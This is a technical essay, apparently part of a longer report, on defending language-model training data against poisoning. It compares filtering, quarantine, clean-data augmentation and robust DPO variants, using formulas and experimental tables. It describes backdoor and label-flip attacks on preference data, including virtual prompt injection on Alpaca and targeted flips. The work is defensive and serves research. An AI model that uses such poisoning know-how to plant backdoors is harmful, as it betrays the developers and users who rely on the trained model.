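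Preference data covers far more subjects than ten classes of pictures, so covering them evenly would take many more verified examples. Developers might find verified poisoned examples among the labels of annotators who fail known-answer questions on a subject. These annotators have probably given other false labels on that subject, which an expert could confirm. The features would have to represent which answer was marked as better, because flipping a pair's label leaves both texts unchanged.

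### Adding clean examples instead

A developer who can't find the tampered examples may still be able to outnumber them with clean ones. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an experiment with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. The researchers poisoned examples on one subject, equal to 0.5 percent of the dataset, and added clean data on the same subject. The more they added, the weaker the attack became. This experiment is close to the direct test proposed earlier, and its result fits the explanation that resistance to tampering comes from relevant clean data.

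The developer doesn't need to know which examples are bad, but must guess their subject. Alpaca had only 131 instructions about Python programming (0.25 percent of the total), and adding more on popular programming languages is straightforward. The researchers point out that nobody can cover every controversial subject this way, and that the extra data makes training more expensive.

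## What is lost when suspicious data is removed?

Because tampering is rare, a filter that discards suspicious examples mostly discards clean ones. In a dataset of a million examples, 250 of them tampered, a filter with a 95 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate removes about 237 tampered examples and leaves about 12. It also removes about 50,000 clean examples, or 210 for each tampered one. At the same detection rate, a filter with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would remove only about 1,000 clean examples.

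A developer can rarely get that improvement just by adjusting the threshold, the score above which the filter discards an example. Raising the threshold saves clean examples but lets more tampered ones through. Suppose the scores of clean examples follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of tampered examples follow an identical curve centred 3.29 higher, the distance that produces rates of 95 and 5 percent. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

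| False alarm rate | Clean examples lost | Tampered examples left | Break-even harm of one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 12 | 4,000 clean examples |
| 1% | 10,000 | 42 | 425 clean examples |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 105 | 34 clean examples |

The last column shows how bad a missed example has to be for that threshold to be the best choice. Let $H$ be the harm from keeping a tampered example and $V$ the value of a clean one. Discarding an example with score $s$ is worthwhile if

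$$\frac{f_t(s)}{f_c(s)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{V}{H}$$

where $f_t(s)$ and $f_c(s)$ are how common that score is among tampered and clean examples, and $\pi$ is the tampered share of the dataset. With 250 in a million, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 3,999. At the 5 percent threshold, the score is equally common in both groups, so the threshold makes sense only if one miss does as much harm as losing about 4,000 clean examples. At the 0.1 percent threshold, the score is 116 times as common among tampered examples, and the break-even harm drops to 34.

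In practice, $H$ varies, because a backdoor works only if enough tampered examples get through together. A developer can instead set a limit on how many get through and choose a detection rate that meets it. If the limit is 50, the filter in this example needs a detection rate of 80 percent, which removes about 7,200 clean examples. Lowering the limit from 50 to 12 removes another 43,000, or more than 1,100 for each additional tampered example caught. The developer also has to guess how many the attacker planted. If there were 500, meeting the limit of 50 would mean losing about 22,000 clean examples.

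$V$ varies even more. Removing one of ten thousand similar arithmetic answers has almost no effect on the model, but removing one of only three examples about a rare drug interaction could leave a gap in what it learns.

### Where the false alarms fall

Filters tend to flag the examples that are hardest to replace. An outlier detector flags a question about a rare disease because few other examples resemble it. A filter based on loss flags text in a dialect the model has seldom seen, because the model's loss on it is higher. A sincere minority judgement contradicts the other labels, so it looks like a label flip. An example that teaches a model to refuse a dangerous request usually has to quote the request, so a list of forbidden words will catch it. Removing flagged data therefore threatens completeness, which is how much of the useful range of the original data survives curation.

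Suppose 2 percent of the examples are in a dialect that raises their scores by one unit in the model above. A threshold that discards 5 percent of the other clean examples discards 26 percent of the dialect examples, about 5 times the rate. A threshold that discards 0.1 percent of the others discards 1.8 percent of the dialect examples. This loss is much smaller but more uneven, because the dialect examples are discarded at 18 times the rate of the others.

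A separate threshold for the dialect could bring its false alarm rate back to 5 percent. But if tampered examples in the dialect score no higher than tampered examples elsewhere, the filter would then catch only 74 percent of them, and an attacker could choose to write in that dialect.

The best-documented case is from pretraining. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, a public dataset filtered from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. It removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a classifier trained on tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too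 large to dismiss.

The filter discarded much text that it wasn't meant to remove. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 excluded documents by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, and some of those pages discussed same-sex marriage.

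The number of documents removed also understates the loss. According to the published totals, the word list removed about 8 percent of documents but 21 percent of tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

The filter caused only part of the imbalance. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the documents in the finished dataset, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11 percent before the word list was applied. Better filtering would have kept more of this text, but the dataset would still have contained very little of it.

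### Cleaning preference data

There doesn't seem to be a comparable audit of preference data that reports false alarm rates by dialect or opinion, but we should expect filtering to make the reward model exaggerate how much people agree. In the ibuprofen example at the start, 73 percent of annotators preferred the answer with the warning, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If a filter treats half of the dissenting labels as mistakes and removes them, the majority grows to 84 percent and the reward difference to 1.7, even though nobody tampered with the data. A later section covers the related bias that trimming introduces into DPO. Removing people can also distort labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they excluded inconsistent annotators.

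The broadest test of cleaning methods so far measured whether they improve the finished model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 methods to four preference datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The most successful method removed a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table compares average scores for some of the methods.

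| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the label if most disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2, many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products with no information about them. Reversing the label can't fix a bad prompt. Some of the flagged pairs also had correct labels, so flipping made them wrong. This matters to a developer who suspects tampering, because flipping a clean pair's label corrupts it just as an attacker would.

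The numbers are erratic, however. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, plus those that most but not all of the six models reject. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the score halved under the unanimous rule and rose by a third under the majority rule. Unstable training seems a more likely explanation than the extra pairs being extraordinarily harmful.

Yeh and Li also conclude that removing between 20 and 30 percent of the data works best. They tested four removal rates with two other methods on four datasets and scored each model in two ways, which gave 16 comparisons. Removing either 20 or 30 percent came out best in only 8 of them. On the reward scores alone, the lowest rate, 10 percent, came out best most often. The 20 to 30 percent figure reflects how much ordinary noise these datasets contain, so copying it would be especially unwise for a defence against tampering.

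These tests can't show how much completeness suffered. A committee of reward models removes labels that conflict with its scores, and another reward model then grades the result, so removing legitimate dissent could look like an improvement. One method kept only 6,000 prompts per dataset, favouring those with the most topic tags, and still matched or beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets. Evidently, removing most of the data doesn't lower an average score much. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they couldn't measure detection or false alarm rates.

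### What a large filter cost in practice

The clearest evidence of what filtering loses at pretraining scale comes from a project that removed dangerous knowledge rather than poison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep openly released models from learning information that could help someone make a biological weapon. They discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

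Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average over four standard tests was 56.05 percent without filtering and 55.53 percent with it. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored some of them, and that model averaged 57.88 percent. Nearly all of this gain came from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after the models had unrelated practice with multiple-choice questions. The effects of filtering on the average are therefore probably too small to distinguish from chance.

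An inaccurate filter can still leave the average nearly unchanged. In one test, the word list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but 42 percent of what it flagged was harmless. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that the list flagged about 54 percent of the harmless documents in that test, where much of the harmless text was ordinary biology. When the classifier checked every flagged document at a looser setting, the share removed from the main phase fell from 8.42 to 0.94 percent. By the classifier's standard, nearly nine in ten of the documents the list discarded could have stayed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect the model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture.

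Their success would be hard to repeat against poisoned data. They knew what they were looking for and built the list from more than 15,000 papers on the target subject, whereas a defender usually has no examples of the attacker's work. They could also miss some relevant documents and still succeed. If 0.94 percent of the 410 million documents in the main phase were relevant and the list missed 2 percent of those, about 77,000 would have remained. The filtered model still did no better than guessing on one version of the biology test, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor.

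The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one because the researchers repeated some of the remaining text. A developer who filters a set of 150 preference pairs about ibuprofen has much less data left to repeat.

### Toxic data that helps, and harmless data that hurts

Some data that developers would want to delete may make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25 percent of the total. Before any correction, the models with more 4chan data were generally more toxic. With 10 percent 4chan data, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale.

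Correcting the models reversed their order on toxicity. After DPO, the model trained with 10 percent toxic data had a toxicity score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained without it. The difference was larger when the researchers shifted the models' activations away from toxicity during generation. A weak shift brought the scores to 16.3 and 36.3, with almost no loss in general language ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was small, at 37.6 against 39.3.

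Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen very little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disrupts those concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers recognised toxicity from their models' activations more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan data. They present the results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but one forum and one small model size are too little evidence for that claim. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effect applies to tendencies such as rudeness, but not to precise knowledge that a model can learn from only a few documents.

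Even if the effect is general, it doesn't justify keeping data suspected of being poisoned. Developers can correct toxicity because they know what it looks like and can test for it. They can't correct a backdoor this way because they know neither its trigger nor the behaviour it produces. The effect supports only the narrower conclusion that a filter for tampering shouldn't also remove text merely because it is offensive.

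Filters can also remove too little, because some damaging examples look entirely harmless. Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary instructions can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests, and *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard toxicity filters miss the examples responsible. The paper's analysis of Llama 3 8B's activations found that the fine-tuned model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant overall.

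Their filter starts with a small set of harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. It computes a compliance direction,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{accept}} - \bar h_{\text{refuse}}$$

where the two terms are the model's average activations over the compliant answers and over the refusals. The filter measures how far each training example would push the model in that direction, and the developer removes the examples with the strongest push before fine-tuning.

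This changes what counts as suspicious, because the score depends on an example's likely effect, not on whether it looks strange or anyone meant harm. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions, often with long answers, were the most likely to weaken safety, so removing them would leave a dataset with fewer detailed explanations. The filter would also probably miss tampering with a different aim. Examples that promote a painkiller may not change compliance, and planted refusals of harmless questions, like those in the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues, would reduce compliance and could rank among the safest examples.

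### Alternatives to deletion

Quarantine keeps flagged examples out of training but doesn't destroy them. The developer can sample them to see whether the filter is removing a dialect or subject, return what reviewers clear, and search those still in quarantine for related examples if the model later misbehaves. At two minutes each, reviewing the 50,000 examples flagged at the 5 percent threshold would take one person about ten months, while reviewing the roughly 1,100 flagged at the 0.1 percent threshold would take a week. Tampered examples still reach training if the filter misses them or reviewers wrongly clear them. Until the review is finished, the model loses as much as it would from deletion.

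A second annotation can repair a label flip while keeping the prompt and both answers, but it can also reduce the share of minority views, depending on how the developer uses the new label. Suppose 27 percent of honest annotators hold a minority view. If the developer keeps only pairs on which the old and new labels agree, the minority's share of the remaining labels falls to 12 percent, since $0.27^2/(0.27^2+0.73^2) = 0.12$. Replacing the old label with the new one removes the flip and keeps the share at 27 percent on average, as long as the new annotator is honest and wasn't chosen by the attacker. Neither approach helps when the attacker has edited an answer and left the label correct, as in the ibuprofen pair without its kidney warning.

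Flagged examples still have some influence if they are given less weight instead of being removed. At a tenth of the normal weight, the 237 tampered examples that the filter caught would count as about 24, and the 12 it missed would bring the total to about 36. That estimate is reasonable for label flips but may be too optimistic for a backdoor, because ordinary clean data does little to weaken one. The next section covers training methods that set these weights automatically.

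Rewriting a suspicious answer with a trusted model keeps its topic and can break up a trigger phrase or an unusual style. It may also turn dialect into standard prose and replace a minority opinion with a more cautious, conventional one. Rewriting probably won't remove tampering with the content, since a faithful rewrite of an answer that recommends a particular brand will still recommend it.

Adding curated clean text avoids false alarms because it removes nothing. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, noticed that safe answers are more predictable to aligned models than harmful ones. They took ordinary question-and-answer examples, most of them unrelated to safety, and had a model rewrite the answers over several rounds. In each round they kept the most predictable versions that were still readable and helpful.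 They then added the rewritten examples to a dataset in which 5 percent of the examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

With an equal amount of curated text, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered fell from 81.5 to 23.5 percent in one test, and its helpfulness score rose slightly. Three other models improved by similar amounts. These results do not fit well with the earlier evidence that clean data helps mainly when it is relevant to the attack. The attacks had no trigger, which may be why text that reinforced the model's usual way of answering also worked against them. Such text would probably have less effect on a backdoor.

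Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Data to Defense*, extended the approach so that it can be used before a customer fine-tunes a model, during fine-tuning, and afterwards to repair a compromised model. The best result they report is safe responses in 100 percent of cases. The repair step is useful because the developer doesn't have to find the harmful examples first. But those examples are still in the dataset, and anyone who trains on it without the curated text is exposed to them again.

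## Can the training algorithm correct for tampered labels?

A training algorithm can undo much of the damage from random label errors if the developer knows roughly how common they are. It is much less reliable against labels that an attacker chose to flip. In one test, two well-known corrections made the model's error several times larger than it was with no correction.

Algorithmic recalibration means compensating for tampered data by reweighting, relabelling or changing the training loss, without information from outside the dataset. Most of these methods keep every pair, so they avoid some of the losses from filtering. But no method can identify the wrong labels from the recorded labels alone, so each has to assume something about the errors.

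### Correcting for a known error rate

In DPO, a pair's scaled margin $z$ is positive when the model favours the recorded label. The loss on that label is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, and the loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-z)$. In the ibuprofen example at the start, $z$ was 0.5, so the two losses were 0.47 and 0.97.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a technique called label smoothing. It treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right:

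$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that the developer believes are flipped. Plain DPO keeps widening the margin on a pair throughout training, though ever more weakly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, cDPO widens the scaled margin only until it reaches 2.2, where the model gives the label a 90 percent probability, and shrinks any margin above that. This limits how thoroughly a model can memorise a flipped pair.

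*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that smoothing doesn't recover the loss that clean labels would have given. Random flips at a rate of 10 percent turn the average loss on a pair into $0.9\,\ell(z) + 0.1\,\ell(-z)$. Smoothing at the same rate mixes the two terms again, which gives $0.82\,\ell(z) + 0.18\,\ell(-z)$.

Their own method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

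$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed label gets −0.125. For the ibuprofen pair, the corrected loss is 0.41 if the label is right and 1.04 if someone has flipped it. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the corrected loss averages $0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times 1.04 = 0.47$, the same as the clean loss. This holds for any model, including a full neural network.

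Because $\ell(-z) - \ell(z) = z$, the correction only adds a constant, here 0.125, to the strength with which each pair pushes towards its recorded label. It doesn't identify which pairs are flipped. A correct label on the ibuprofen pair pushes with a strength of 0.50 instead of 0.38, and a flipped one with 0.75 instead of 0.62. The flipped pairs therefore do more harm than they would without the correction, and the method relies on the more numerous correct pairs to outweigh them.

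Correcting for flipped labels gets harder as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5. At 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, and at 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5, so small chance variations in the data outweigh the signal. At 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. For log-linear models with varied enough data, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does on clean data. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

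Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They took the preferences from a sentiment classifier and reversed 40 percent of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, DPO's reviews scored 0.88 out of 1 for positive tone, cDPO's scored 0.83, and rDPO's scored 0.99, the same as DPO's when trained on clean data. The test suited the theory well because they had dropped pairs without a clear winner and reversed the preferences at random.

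A developer seldom knows the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. That is reasonable for ordinary noise, but if the held-out labels come from the same annotators, they contain the same tampering, and the developer may pick the value that best reproduces the tampering.

### Letting the model decide which labels to trust

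Other methods don't need a flip rate. They use the model's own opinion during training to decide how much each label should count.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\, e^{-\ell(z)/\beta'} \,\big]$$

Dr. DPO adds a setting, $\beta'$, that controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of pairs whose recorded labels the model considers improbable. Each pair gets a weight proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, where $z$ is its scaled margin. At the default, $\beta' = 1$, this expression is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. A flipped pair with a scaled margin of −3 pushes on the model with a strength of 0.95 under plain DPO. Dr. DPO multiplies that by a weight of 0.05, which reduces it to about 0.05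 before the weights are rescaled to average 1.

Wu, Xie and colleagues give an example in which a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'$ set to 0.1, the flipped pair's weight drops to zero. At the default of 1, the clean pair's weight would be about 1.4 and the flipped pair's about 0.6, so the flipped pair would still have considerable influence on training.

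The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying". Distributionally robust training normally prepares for the worst case by giving difficult examples more weight, but Dr. DPO gives them less. Yang and colleagues point out this reversal and its main danger, that clean but difficult comparisons can also have a high loss.

CompassDPO, from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, combines soft relabelling with a limit on large losses. For the first 30 percent of training, it accepts every label while the model forms a view. After that, in each batch, it looks for pairs whose labels the model most strongly disagrees with and uses a mixed loss for them:

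$$\tilde\ell = (1-w)\,\ell(z) + w\,\ell(-z)$$

Most pairs keep $w = 0$, and setting $w = 1$ in effect reverses a pair's label. The average of $w$ over a batch can't exceed a budget, which Liu, Yang and colleagues set at 0.3. A second step lowers the largest 30 percent of losses in the batch part of the way towards the cutoff, and lowers them more when the model separates the batch poorly. When Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the two steps separately, limiting large losses helped more than relabelling.

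### How well this works on random flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues compared all these methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, after flipping up to 30 percent of the training labels at random. The table shows how often Pythia 2.8B's answers won pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
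| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Dr. DPO and CompassDPO have most of their advantage over DPO even with no added flips. Either the original labels contain many errors or these methods also train better for reasons unrelated to errors, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The model won 40.2 percent of comparisons before any of this training. Going from no added flips to 30 percent, CompassDPO loses more points than DPO, 4.8 against 2.4, but its initial gain over that baseline was larger. At 30 percent flips, DPO keeps only 40 percent of its gain, while Dr. DPO and CompassDPO each keep about three quarters.

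The share of unsafe answers shows a similar gap, according to an automatic classifier. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the share was 69 percent for DPO, 32 percent for Dr. DPO and 22 percent for CompassDPO.

rDPO's weak results may be due more to the model than to the method. Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the flip test only on Pythia. When they trained Llama 3 8B on the unaltered dataset, its win rate was 82 percent with rDPO, about the same as with Dr. DPO, compared with 69 percent with DPO.

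Wu, Xie and colleagues found the same ranking on HH-RLHF, but with smaller gaps. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, Pythia 2.8B ranked 58.5 percent of clean test pairs correctly after DPO, 58.7 percent after cDPO, 60.6 percent after rDPO and 62.7 percent after Dr. DPO. GPT-4 judged the Dr. DPO model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 56.7 percent of the time with no added flips and 61.7 percent of the time with 40 percent of the labels flipped. Flipping that many labels shouldn't improve a model, so differences of a few points in such win rates probably don't mean much.

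### When the errors take sides

Random flips are the easy case because correct labels stay in the majority on every subject. Suppose instead that many near-identical pairs compare the same two kinds of answer, and that the model can learn its preference on them independently of everything else. The formulas then determine how strongly each method makes the model prefer the answer with more recorded votes:

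| Method | 73% of labels favour the warning | 67% of labels oppose it after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73% | 67% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 68% | 63% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 79% | 71% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

The values in the table are calculated, not measured. The middle column shows the honest disagreement about ibuprofen from the first section, and the last column shows the attack that flipped 100 of 150 labels. Dr. DPO pushes the model's preference to the extreme because, at $\beta' = 1$, its loss depends only on the average of $\sigma(z)$ over the pairs, and training can always raise that average by making the model favor the majority label more strongly. CompassDPO should also push toward the extreme, since it relabels pairs whose labels contradict the model's preference.

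The training methods that best handle randomly flipped labels treat disagreement as error. If the labels are honest, these methods erase minority views from what the model learns, even though every pair stays in the dataset. When most labels on a subject favor the attacker, they push the model further toward the attacker's preference. cDPO reduces the attacker's influence, but only by making the model less confident in all its preferences.

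### Limiting what a flip can do

Yang and colleagues designed their methods for label flips chosen by an attacker. The methods give less influence to pairs where a flip could do a lot of damage, without trying to work out which labels are wrong.

This relies on the fixed gradient shift that gave the minimum number of flips earlier. To derive it, let $\psi(x, y)$ be the list of features that a log-linear model uses for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The scaled margin is

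$$z = \beta\,(\theta \cdot v - b), \qquad v = \psi(x, y_w) - \psi(x, y_l)$$

where $v$ is the difference in features between the two answers and $b$ is a constant from the reference model. With the recorded label, the gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$. Reversing the label changes the sign of $v$, $b$ and $z$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. The difference is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v = \beta v$$

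because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. The parameters $\theta$ have dropped out, so the shift is the same at every stage of training.

The length of that shift is the pair's impact score, $s = \beta \lVert v \rVert$. The score is high when the two answers have very different features and close to zero when they are nearly identical. Swapping the answers doesn't change the length of $v$, so a developer can compute the scores from tampered data before training begins. A high score is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the pair.

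Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer thinks possible. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weight. The pair ranked $r$ among the top $K$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how gradual the reduction is. In the main experiment, with $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the highest-scoring pair kept 9 percent of its weight and the pair halfway down the top $K$ kept 30 percent.

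Both methods can steer training away from the right course in two ways. Let $F$ be the DPO loss on the full dataset with clean labels, $F_R$ the loss that the defence would use if the labels were clean, and $\tilde F_R$ the loss it actually uses on the tampered labels. Then

$$\nabla \tilde F_R - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_R - \nabla F)}_{\text{bias from the defence}} + \underbrace{(\nabla \tilde F_R - \nabla F_R)}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

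The first term is what the developer loses by discarding good data, and it would be there even without an attacker. The second is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. For Trim-K on $N$ pairs, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{bias} \le \frac{K\delta + S_K}{N}, \qquad \text{surviving attack} \le \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $S_K$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores and $\delta$ is the next score after them.

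### A bound that cannot show trimming is better

An invented example, not taken from Yang and colleagues, shows how useful this guarantee is. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the attacker can flip 100 of them. The 100 highest-scoring pairs each score 0.2, and the rest each score 0.02.

Without a defence, the attacker does best by flipping the top 100 pairs. If those shifts all point the same way, they move the average gradient by $100 \times 0.2 / 10{,}000 = 0.0020$. After trimming, only the weaker pairs remain, and the attacker can move the average by at most $100 \times 0.02 / 9{,}900$, or about 0.0002, which is a tenth of the shift without trimming.

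But the bias from trimming could be as large as $(100 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.2)/10{,}000 = 0.0022$. The guaranteed limit with the defence is therefore about 0.0024, which is worse than the 0.0020 without it.

The closed-form bound cannot show that trimming beats doing nothing, whatever the scores, because the worst case without a defence is at most $S_K/N$ and the limit on the bias is $S_K/N$ plus something more. The bound only guarantees that the combined error stays below a known ceiling.

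The actual bias is often smaller, because the bound assumes that every discarded pair would have pushed at full strength in the same direction. At the first training step, every scaled margin is zero, so every pair pushes at half strength. The bias in the example is then at most 0.0011, and the total of 0.0013 is below 0.0020. Later in training, the closed form does not rule out the larger bias, so whether trimming helps has to be tested by experiment.

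### Experiments with chosen flips

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. They trained a log-linear model, rather than a language model, on 384 numbers that a small, fixed text encoder produced for each answer. They flipped 48,000 labels, or 30 percent, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks.

The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and a model trained by DPO on clean labels. Here, KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to the same 100 candidate answers, and it is zero if the probabilities match. "Anchored" models were trained with an extra penalty for moving their parameters away from those of the reference model.

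| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, anchored | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, anchored | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
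| Soft-Trim-K, anchored | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

On random flips, rDPO did best by a wide margin. The targeted flips aimed to drive the model in roughly the opposite direction from clean training. On these, rDPO ended almost four times as far off course as plain DPO, even though Yang and colleagues had given it the correct flip rate. One would expect this from the constant extra push when the flipped labels all pull the same way. Dr. DPO did about as badly. Without an attack, it ended up almost exactly where DPO did, which is puzzling because its formula should sharpen the preferences in clean data too.

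Trimming worked very well against the highest-impact flips, but in that test the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. A real attacker who knew about the defence would choose others. In the targeted attack, Trim-K discarded only 42 percent of the flipped pairs, compared with the 30 percent that discarding at random would catch. The unanchored versions did slightly worse than no defence, because they discarded clean data and kept most of the flipped pairs.

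Against targeted flips, anchoring alone cut DPO's error from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming cut it only a little further, to 0.118. To check whether the impact scores mattered, Yang and colleagues also trimmed pairs chosen at random. Trimming by score was better than random trimming in all ten trials under both deliberate attacks, but worse on clean data and with random flips.

Two other methods, WDPO and KLDPO, did even better on targeted flips, with errors of 0.103 and 0.107, although they were designed to handle changes in the population whose preferences the data represents, rather than tampering. But both already had errors of about 0.09 with no attack. Their error barely depends on the labels, which suggests that they resist tampering partly by learning less from the data.

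### Smaller attacks and a wrong guess for K

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, flipping between 5 and 30 percent of the labels. The errors in this table come from comparing only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the errors above.

| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | DPO, anchored | Trim-K | Trim-K, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
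| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When 5 percent of the labels were flipped, the anchored defences did more damage than the attack. They were clearly worthwhile on all three datasets only when 20 percent were flipped. That is a very large attack, since flipping 0.3 percent was enough in the reward-model study discussed earlier. The measure also averages over many prompts, so an attack confined to one subject, such as painkillers, would barely change it. We therefore can't tell from these results whether trimming would protect a single subject.

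The guarantee also requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, which the developer has to guess. On clean data with $K$ set at 30 percent, Trim-K introduced an error of 0.018 in the main experiment, and Soft-Trim-K introduced an error of 0.007. Yang and colleagues then fixed a 20 percent attack and varied the guess from 0 to 32 percent. For unanchored Trim-K, a higher guess generally increased the error, which rose from 0.082 to 0.110 on HH-RLHF. The anchored version's error hardly changed, staying between 0.063 and 0.064 on that dataset, so a wrong $K$ does little harm when anchoring provides most of the protection.

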